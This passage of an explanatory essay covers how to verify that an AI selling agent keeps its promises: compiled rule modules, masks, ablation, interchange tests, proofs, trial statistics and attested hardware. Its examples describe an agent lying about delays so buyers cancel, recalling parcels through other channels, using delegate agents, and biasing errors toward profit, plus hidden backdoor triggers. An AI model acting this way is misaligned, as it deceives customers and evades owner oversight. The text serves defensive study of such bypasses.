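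A larger bonus helps. Sah's compiler uses weights of +254 and −256 to turn the circuit's result into logits, and in the cases described earlier the circuit's lead made sampling errors negligible. The designer needs a limit on the host's scores to guarantee such a lead. The owner can also log the lead each time the module acts. A drop from 40 to 10 after an update would warn the owner well before the agent first breaks a promise.

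A hard mask avoids the competition by setting the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity before sampling. The softmax then gives those tokens zero probability, whatever the host's scores or the temperature. Masking only "hold" would leave "wait" available, so the software should permit only tokens that continue a valid shipping call for order 17 and keep the mask on until the call is complete.

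The mask is ordinary code, so someone who copies the model gets the module's 12 logits without the mask. In that copy, the leak rate again depends on the host.

### Actions that don't pass through the module

Even if the shipping call works perfectly, the seller's other actions can defeat the commitment. After the parcel has left, the policy could email the carrier to ask for it back. It could also ask another agent, with its own login to the stock system, to sell the last part before the buyer pays. In both cases, the buyer would get nothing even though the module worked correctly.

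The policy could even use the rule's release clause. Suppose it falsely tells the buyer that the part will be three months late and suggests that she cancel. If she does, `cancelled` becomes true and the module correctly stops the shipment. The seller's rule has no line that refunds a cancelled order, and the hourly loop skips cancelled orders, so the seller can keep both the part and the 6. Adding a refund would return her money, but the lie could still make her lose a deal she wanted.

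Leskelä raises the related problem that an agent might secretly change something in its surroundings before redesigning itself to be easy to inspect. Checking for such changes would take a lot of effort. The agent could also have started processes that are no longer part of it. For example, the seller might have told the carrier last month to return all parcels addressed to a certain town. Inspecting the seller today, including every line of its code, wouldn't reveal that instruction.

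Delegation can sometimes help an agent make commitments. Leskelä describes how a company can appoint a manager whose only task is to keep it in the market, whatever the effect on profit. This changes how rivals expect the company to respond to threats. But she points out that a delegate as complex as the agent behind it may be no easier to trust. A delegate trained openly for a single negotiation would be easier to check, but someone still has to carry out the deal, and that may again require a more capable agent. In the shop, a delegate that can use the carrier's website without passing through the gate is another way around the rule.

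To find these bypasses, the owner needs records from outside the agent. If the module's log shows order 17 as shipped but the carrier's record shows the parcel came back, something happened on another channel. Complaints from buyers who cancelled could also reveal a pattern of invented delays.

The main remedy is to take away every login that the policy or its delegates could use to defeat the promise. Only the module can log in to the carrier, the bank and the stock system. The rule must also cover later steps, for example by forbidding a recall until the buyer has the part. Emails are harder to control because the policy can persuade people without a login. Ordinary code could write and send all messages about delivery dates using the order record, but the policy would then be less useful for answering unusual questions.

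### Changing the rule or what feeds it

An owner can remove the rule by installing a new version of the seller without the module. A policy that can write to the module's folder could also remove it. Both changes are easy to detect if someone compares the file's fingerprint with the published one.

Retraining can cause the same damage without changing the module's fingerprint. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a system, DeepProbLog, that learned good concepts on one task and quickly lost them while learning a second. The rules didn't change, and accuracy stayed high because the new, wrong concepts fitted both the second task and the replayed examples from the first.

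This could happen when the shop adds a sensible rule, such as holding an order if the address is incomplete. After retraining, the email reader might report incomplete addresses as cancellations, because the seller holds the order either way. If the owner has also added the refund for cancelled orders, buyers who forgot their postcode would get their money back instead of a chance to correct the address. Retraining can also reduce the module's influence on the output, as it did for part of the Cajal experiment.

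The fingerprint should therefore cover the grounding network, the host's weights and the sampling settings as well as the module. A mismatch shows only that something has changed, so after every update the owner must repeat the tests on labelled emails and compare the symbols directly. For orders already paid for, the simplest remedy is to keep the old version running until those parcels arrive.

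### Bypass by accident and bypass in pursuit of a goal

A seller that swaps 2 and 6 keeps the money of buyers who paid in full and ships them nothing, but it also ships to customers who paid only 2. Accidental errors usually go in both directions like this. They arise when several readings do equally well in training and it happens to settle on a wrong one. A policy that seeks profit would have a reason to make only the errors that increase its profit.

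To tell an accident from a goal, the owner can check whether the errors favour the seller, whether they become more common as orders grow, and what happens after a repair. The last check is the most informative. If the owner fixes the digit reader and the failures stop, the cause was probably an accident. If payments are now read correctly but invoices start to go out without order numbers, a goal is more likely.

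None of this is conclusive, because training for profit can produce one-sided errors without any planning by the policy. When several readings fit the labels equally well, even a weak reward for profit might determine which one training selects. A reader that slightly underestimates large payments could fit the same labels as a correct one and would earn more. This is a conjecture, since the shortcut experiments rewarded only correct answers and compliance with the rules. If it is right, a seller can have a selective bypass that nobody designed and that does not appear in its logged reasoning.

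Models already look for ways around obstacles outside toy settings. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Labels and varied tests work well against accidental bypasses, because the errors occur whether or not anyone is testing. If the policy has a goal, closing one route at a time is less reliable, and a good record is weaker evidence. Leskelä notes that if the stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. A buyer would expect an honest seller to ship a thousand small orders on time, but would expect the same from a seller waiting to cheat on a large one. Removing the policy's logins works whether the bypass is accidental or serves a goal, because nobody needs to know why the policy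 would have used them.

### Which designs answer the doubt about modular minds

Leskelä doubted that anyone could separate a module from the rest of an agent's reasoning cleanly enough to rule out secret defection. For the spare-part promise, one design largely answers her by keeping the module outside that reasoning. Ordinary code reads the bank record, holds the only login to the carrier, and ships the part if the learned policy hasn't. No step between payment and shipment then depends on that policy.

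The second bank account from the earlier example remains a problem, but the owner can solve it by putting the account number in the published rule and having the code write every invoice. The buyer then has to check one number before she pays. She still depends on the owner not to replace the code and on somebody to put the right part in the box.

A compiled circuit comes close if the shop's software triggers it and a hard mask protects the whole shipping call. It still shares a network with the host, so the buyer needs evidence that the numbers inside it behave as intended. Leskelä's doubt applies fully to a circuit that runs only when the host writes the words that trigger it, or whose result the host can outweigh. It also applies fully to a rule distilled into the model's weights, where the buyer has no separate module to inspect, and to any design in which an unchecked network supplies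 the symbols.

The code-based design works because paying and shipping leave records that a few lines of code can read. Suppose the seller also promises to tell the buyer honestly whether the part fits her older machine. Code can make sure she gets an answer within a day, but judging whether the answer is honest takes the same knowledge of machines as writing it. If another network makes that judgement, the buyer is relying on a learned component again.

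## Testing the finished agent and showing the result to the other party

The owner can find many escape routes by reading the design, but only tests on the finished seller show whether its host takes them. For a compiled rule, three tests provide most of the evidence. The owner should run them on a copy with the carrier and the bank disconnected, because some of the tests make the seller ship unpaid orders.

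| Test | What the tester does | What a bound seller does | How a result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Switches the module off | Stops shipping reliably | Other parts compensate, so the module looks unimportant |
| Swap | Gives the module's output the value from another order | Acts on the swapped value | The seller may behave differently on orders unlike the tested ones |
| Fixed verdict | Holds the output at "deliver" and changes everything else | Ships every time and does nothing forbidden | Nobody may have tried the input that triggers an exception |

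### Switching the module off

Suppose the compiled pledge rule sits inside the host, and its `deliver` dimension is 1 whenever the seller owes a part. The tester runs 200 paid orders normally, then runs them again with `deliver` held at 0. If the seller ships 99% of them in the first run and 60% in the second, the module clearly matters. If the figures are 99% and 98%, the host seems to ship almost everything without it. The host learned to do this in training and may not do it for an order for 6,000, so the tester should compare the runs separately for small and large orders.

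Researchers call this kind of removal ablation. They can set a component's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Zero is risky because the component may never output it in normal use, and the network may then fail only because its state is unfamiliar. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to contain known circuits. When they replaced components' outputs with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the answers. Other components also had an effect when set to zero, which could mean that the circuits weren't quite as intended or that zeros are a poor test.

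Setting `deliver` alone to zero is safe, because the program uses zero to mean "no pledge". But zeroing a whole circuit of the kind Sah builds would also erase the reference dimension, which always holds a 1 in normal use.

### Self-repair

Removal can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that self-repair also happens when researchers remove single attention heads, across the full range of text used in training, but is imperfect and noisy.

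In a well-studied case, GPT-2 small is given a text in which Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, and the correct next word is "Mary". Three attention heads help to produce this name, whose logit is 2.57 higher than that of "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

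The seller's host can read "I've just paid" in the buyer's email, so it may be able to make the shipping call without the module. If so, it could ship nearly all the test orders with the module off. That result would not show that the module does nothing or that it is safe to leave out. The host's own method has no readable rule, and nobody knows on which orders it would fail.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore removes the main components first, then removes each remaining component in turn and measures how much its effect has grown. On the GPT-2 example, this ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network. The tester could likewise hold `deliver` at 0, remove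 each of the host's heads in turn, and list those whose removal now stops shipments.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. They gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. Instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, they changed it gradually and measured what each later component contributed to the verdict. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for normal, 0 for none and −1 for fully reversed, the contribution was close to

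E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and γ is a fixed slope. A backup that waits for a failure would produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. These 52 work against the signal all the time, so deleting the signal merely releases their opposition. The same pattern held for seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 example.

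A component like this inside the seller would weaken the module on every order. The tester can look for it by setting `deliver` to 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 and recording how far "ship" leads "hold" each time. Suppose the module's own weights should add 12 to the lead between 0 and 1, but the lead rises by only 7. Then something later in the network is subtracting 5. This is a form of the learned correction from the pendulum experiment, and the owner can find it before any order fails. The test needs repeating on large orders, since Ahmad and colleagues studied one simple kind of judgement, in models with no profit to gain from it.

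### Swapping a value between two orders

A stronger test checks whether the seller's action follows the module's output when that output conflicts with everything else the host can see. The tester runs the seller on order 18, which is unpaid, and records its `deliver` value, 0. The tester then runs order 17, which is paid, but replaces its `deliver` value with the recorded 0. A seller that the module governs will hold the part, even though the email still mentions a payment. In the opposite swap, where order 18 gets the `deliver` value from order 17, such a seller will ship the part although no money has arrived.

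This is an interchange intervention. Let IntInv(M, b, s, V) be the output of a system M on input b when its internal variable V has the value it would have on input s. The program behind the module has the same variable, so the tester can make the same swap there and check whether

IntInv(seller, b, s, `deliver`) = IntInv(program, b, s, `deliver`).

Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two sides agree. Here "output" should mean whether the part ships, since the program doesn't specify the wording of an email. Self-repair can't hide a problem as easily in this test, because if the host has its own route from the email to the shipping call, that route will keep shipping order 17 after the swap and the accuracy will fall.

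Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained language models to report the activity of one of their own neurons. On ordinary text, the reports followed the true values closely. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron with a random value, the reports mostly failed to follow, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals correlated with it. A host could likewise learn to predict the module's output from the email. It would then agree with the module on every normal order without using it, and ordinary tests would miss this.

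Knowing where `deliver` is gives the tester a large advantage. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carried digit in a language model that adds four-digit numbers. Training selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions at one layer as the digit's likely location. Swapping them should have changed each answer to the one the other carry would give. On 64 new pairs, it did so in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. A buyer who receives a seller with a distilled rule would face the same kind of search. If it failed, she wouldn't know whether the rule was missing or she had looked in the wrong place.

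High interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, because a network can line up with a proposed algorithm without implementing it, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out. For example, a seller that follows `deliver` on orders up to 5,000 and its own judgement above that would pass every swap between small orders.

### Fixing the verdict and changing the rest

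The remaining test holds `deliver` at 1 and varies everything the learned part can respond to: the price, the customer's tone and language, the private instructions, the date, and the random numbers used for sampling. The tester can also replace parts of the host's internal state with their values from other orders. The host may choose a different carrier or write a different reply, but every run must include a shipping call for order 17 and no forbidden actions at any point.

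The tester needs a written list of forbidden actions, such as asking the carrier to return the parcel, giving out an unmonitored account number, or inventing a delay so that the buyer cancels. The disconnected tools must record every attempted call. Invented delays are harder to detect, because someone must compare each email with the order record. The tester should then repeat the test with `deliver` set to 0, since a seller that always ships would pass the first run.

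Ten features with three settings each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible test orders. Fewer than 20 well-chosen orders can include every pair of settings, but they would miss an exception that needs three conditions at once, such as a large order from a new customer on a Friday. The owner should therefore spend most of the tests on the conditions where breaking the promise would be most profitable.

All three tests also apply to a seller whose rule is ordinary code. The tester can turn off the hourly loop, change the `paid` entry in a test database, or hold the entry fixed while varying the emails. The tests are easier with ordinary code because it doesn't compensate for a missing part unless somebody wrote a backup.

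### Training a network to pass the tests

Interchange intervention training makes the swaps while the network is being trained, and penalises it whenever its answer differs from the program's. But it swaps only the components that correspond to something in the program, a gap that Gupta and colleagues set out to close. In their example, a network with three nodes should compute 3x + 2, and one node is assigned to the circuit. The network can give correct answers and pass every swap while the other two nodes still influence the output.

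Their stricter version also swaps the components outside the circuit and requires that nothing happens. If y_b is the correct answer for input b, the added penalty is

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(network, b, s, V_outside)),

summed over pairs of inputs b and s. The total loss also contains the ordinary swap penalty and a penalty for wrong answers without any swap. Gupta and colleagues used programs compiled by Tracr as the models to imitate. They trained their 16 main networks until every swap inside the circuit matched the program and no swap outside it changed an answer, which usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card. In networks trained without the strictness penalty, components outside the circuit consistently affected the answers.

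For the seller, the penalty would have to be narrower. It should count only changes in whether the part ships, because the host is supposed to influence carriers and emails. The result would also hold only for orders like those in training. Gupta and colleagues point out that outside components need not stay neutral on other inputs, and the same weakness made the distilled models fail when z replaced y.

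The strict method has spread since 2024, but mostly to more small networks. *InterpBench* contains 86 very small networks, each with one task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes 600 more, made from six hand-written programs that detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. All were at least 96% accurate, which would satisfy the factory owner but not a buyer with an error limit of 1%. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt on 30 further programs. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. Nobody seems to have applied the full method to a large language model with a conversational host.

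Tang and colleagues applied related ideas to somewhat larger models, mainly ones with 1 and 2 billion parameters. They repaired the models by training them to report a neuron's overwritten values as well as its natural ones. The reports then matched the neuron's value much better, and they also became more accurate on unfamiliar text such as Bengali. But the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of training, so an owner who adds a second variable to the module would have to train the host on that one too.

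*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) makes a behaviour easier to test by concentrating it in fewer connections. The method removes the least important connections, trains a small adapter until the model's outputs match the original's using only the remaining connections, and repeats this as long as accuracy holds. Across eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the best standard search on the unmodified model. A computer can test all 8,192 subsets of a circuit with 13 connections, but not the 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of one with 400. Of the 19 circuits small enough to test this way, 11 contained nothing removable. Removing connections in pairs also revealed dependencies that single removals had missed.

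An owner could use this on the host's route from `deliver` to the shipping call. But Senthil Kumar's circuits are sufficient, meaning they can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network carries misleading information. The rest of the network is still present in the working seller and may itself affect other orders. Strict training targets that effect directly, so the two methods would complement each other.

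### Recovering a program from the weights

A seller might hand over compiled weights without the source, or with a source that the buyer doesn't trust. The buyer would then want to translate the weights back into a program. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to do this. For training data, they generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each with Tracr.

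On 1,000 new examples, 91% of the recovered programs ran, 73% behaved the same as the original, and 26% matched it exactly. Some differences were harmless. In one case the decompiler wrote "x if x is positive, otherwise 0" where the original had "the absolute value of x", but x was never negative.

The decompiler's translation is wrong 27% of the time, but a buyer may be able to check it herself. Tracr is a fixed procedure, so she can compile the recovered program and compare the result with the seller's weights. If the weights match, the translation is right. If they don't, she has learned little, because two programs with the same behaviour can compile to different weights.

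The method is far from ready for real agents. The decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it can translate. Thurnherr and Riesen expect trouble with trained weights, which are dense and irregular, while Tracr's are mostly zero. They also say a person may need several minutes to work out what even a short RASP program does. The random programs weren't written to deceive anyone, and a dishonest seller would choose a form that the decompiler tends to get wrong.

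The approximate Python programs in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* could replace a quarter of the attention heads in three ordinary trained models while raising perplexity by an average of as little as 16%. Some of that success is less impressive than it looks, because in TinyLlama, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until roughly a quarter were gone.

### What a proof can cover

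Formal verification goes beyond tests by proving a statement for every input in a range. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrates the difference with two tiny networks. One computes the larger of two numbers exactly, as max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. The other has the same structure but different weights, and only approximates the maximum. It returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, all of which are correct when rounded to whole numbers. For 4 and 6,000, however, it returns about 5,983. A verifier checking whether the error is always below 1 for inputs up to 10,000 would find such a case by itself.

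The statement has to be precise, and the method fails on a whole language model because nobody can write such a statement for it. Bollig notes that if anyone could write down exactly what counts as a picture of a dog, nobody would need a network to recognise one. The same is true of an honest answer about whether a part fits. Size is the other obstacle, since even modest networks have millions of parameters and the host has billions.

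The compiled part has neither problem. A verifier can prove that `deliver` becomes 1 after every PLEDGE token and stays 0 without one, in the number format the seller uses (a proof about exact numbers wouldn't have caught the rounding errors in Sah's circuits). The proof can extend past `deliver` to the shipping call only if a hard mask and ordinary code pass the result to the carrier, because it then holds whatever scores the host produces. Even then, it doesn't cover an email from the host asking the carrier to send the parcel back.

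Inspecting the host can't close this gap completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a hidden trigger that no practical test of the network's answers will find. Under the same assumptions, even studying the weights won't reveal the trigger in some kinds of network.

### How many clean trials are enough

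Since no proof covers the host, the buyer has to estimate the leak rate from trials. If the true rate is ℓ and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − ℓ)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − ℓ)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives ℓ ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher leak rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

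The factory owner can accept a leak rate of 8.7%, so 33 clean trials are just enough for her. The buyer who stands to lose 200 has a limit just under 1% and needs 303 clean trials. To support a rate of 0.1%, the seller needs about 3,000. If the factory owner wants to allow for one failure, she needs 53 trials instead of 33. She has to choose that number beforehand, because adding trials after a failure until the figures look good makes the bound too optimistic.

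These numbers apply only to situations like those tested, so the trials must be orders of the size the factory owner would place, and the seller must not be able to recognise them as trials. They should also vary as real orders do, since she would learn very little from 33 copies of the same email.

With a compiled rule, she can work out the chance of a wrong draw on a given order from the logits, by checking how far "ship" leads the other tokens. She doesn't have to sample that order thousands of times. She still needs to test many different orders, since the lead may be smaller on the next one.

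It also matters who runs the trials. Suppose a seller whose agent has a leak rate of 8.7% privately runs 20 batches of 33 trials. There is about a 64% chance that at least one batch is clean, and the seller can show the buyer that batch and hide the rest. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and choose which results to reveal. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by selecting results, no equilibrium gives the sender the full benefit of the public commitment. An honest shop would therefore gain from making extra trials impossible to hide, for example by having an outside tester run all of them and publish the total.

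### Whether the tested seller is the one that acts

Suppose the factory owner has seen 33 clean trials and a proof about the module, and is about to send money to a server she can't see. The seller that answers might not be the one that was tested, or its owner might replace it an hour later. A second agent might also have access to the same parcels.

A cryptographic hash solves part of this problem. It is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single weight in the file produces an entirely different hash. Computing it takes seconds for a file of a few gigabytes. If the tester publishes the hash of the seller that passed, anyone with a file can check whether it is the same seller, provided the hashed file includes the private instructions as well as the weights. But the buyer usually has no file, and the server could send her the right hash while running something else.

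Attested hardware is meant to close that gap. The processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When it loads the seller, it hashes what it loads and keeps the program's memory encrypted, so that the owner of the machine can't alter it unnoticed. The buyer sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash. She checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the tester's. The random number prevents the shop from replaying an old answer.

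Protected mode is already fast enough for practical use. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that it slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. But the buyer has to trust the manufacturer, and someone with physical access to the machine may still defeat the protection. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data from a server's memory and extract the kind of keys that sign these statements. A shop selling spare parts probably wouldn't bother with such an attack, but one that handles orders worth millions might.

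A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The seller publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that these weights produced the answer from the given input. Generating these proofs is slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes to generate on a graphics card and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer systems are probably faster, but proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. A 15-minute wait would be tolerable for one decision about an expensive order, but not for every email.

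The spare-part seller can avoid most of that work if ordinary code carries out its rule. The proof then has to cover only the few lines that read the bank record and call the carrier, as in Gabbay's certificates, and not the language model. The bank would have to sign its record, because the proof is worthless if the record is false.

Both techniques cover only a single moment. The buyer can't know from an attestation at noon what software will run 36 hours later, when the hourly loop has to ship her part. She can ask for another attestation then, but the shop will already have her money. It's better to have the hardware release the bank and carrier logins only to software with the published hash. A replacement seller then couldn't access her payment, but it also couldn't ship her part, which is another reason to keep the old version running for orders already paid.

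Other agents are the hardest possibility to rule out. An attestation proves that a certain program runs on a certain machine, but not that the owner has no second machine. If the owner also has a login at the carrier, another agent could recall the parcel after the attested one has shipped it. The buyer therefore needs outside help. The carrier could confirm that the shop's account accepts commands only from the key inside the attested hardware, or could promise not to return parcels without the recipient's consent. Each assurance adds someone she has to trust, but a carrier usually has little to gain from one stolen spare part.

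### When an inspection reveals too much

A seller may have honest reasons to refuse inspection. Suppose its private instructions allow it to accept any price above 4.20. A buyer who examines the whole agent for hidden exceptions will also find that number, and will offer 4.21 instead of 6. If the seller keeps everything secret to prevent this, a cautious buyer will refuse to trade, even though both sides wanted the sale.

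*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies this problem with an example about two countries on the verge of war. One country knows whether its army is strong, and the other doesn't. Inspectors could find out, and the countries could then divide the territory without fighting. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is the first country's weak point, and the other country could use that for a sneak attack. Without that information it wouldn't try one, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that neither side wanted.

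In their solution, each player submits a device that reveals the player's private information only to players whose own devices do the same and carry out the agreed action. It keeps the information secret from anyone else and punishes them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could expect if the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. This extends Tennenholtz's result to players who have private information. In the shop, the seller would reveal its instructions only to a buyer's agent that had already committed to pay 6.

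The simplest version of the device recognises only exact partners, like CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a program that simulates the others, based on Oesterheld's, and stops with a small probability ε at each level. A player who deviates from it can gain at most

δ = u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where u is the highest payoff in the game. For ε = 5%, that is 10.8% of u, and for ε = 1% it is about 2%. The programs share random numbers but never learn how deep in the simulation they are. A program that knew could cooperate whenever it was being simulated and defect when it counted.

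All this assumes that a player can demonstrate that the code it has shared governs its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this a practical obstacle, and say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency that their theorems require. They suggest modular designs that expose the code for a player's strategy but not the code for its private information. A hybrid seller already has roughly this form, since it can publish the module and the gate while keeping the minimum price private in the host's instructions.

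The buyer has to test the complete seller, including those instructions. Another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's suggestions suits this well. Both agents put copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside. The box passes on only the agreed outputs, and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send anything more. Attested hardware could serve as the box. The buyer's copy would run its trial orders there against a full copy of the seller and report only how many trials it ran and how many the seller failed. The buyer would learn whether the leak rate is low enough for her, and the seller's minimum price would stay in the box.
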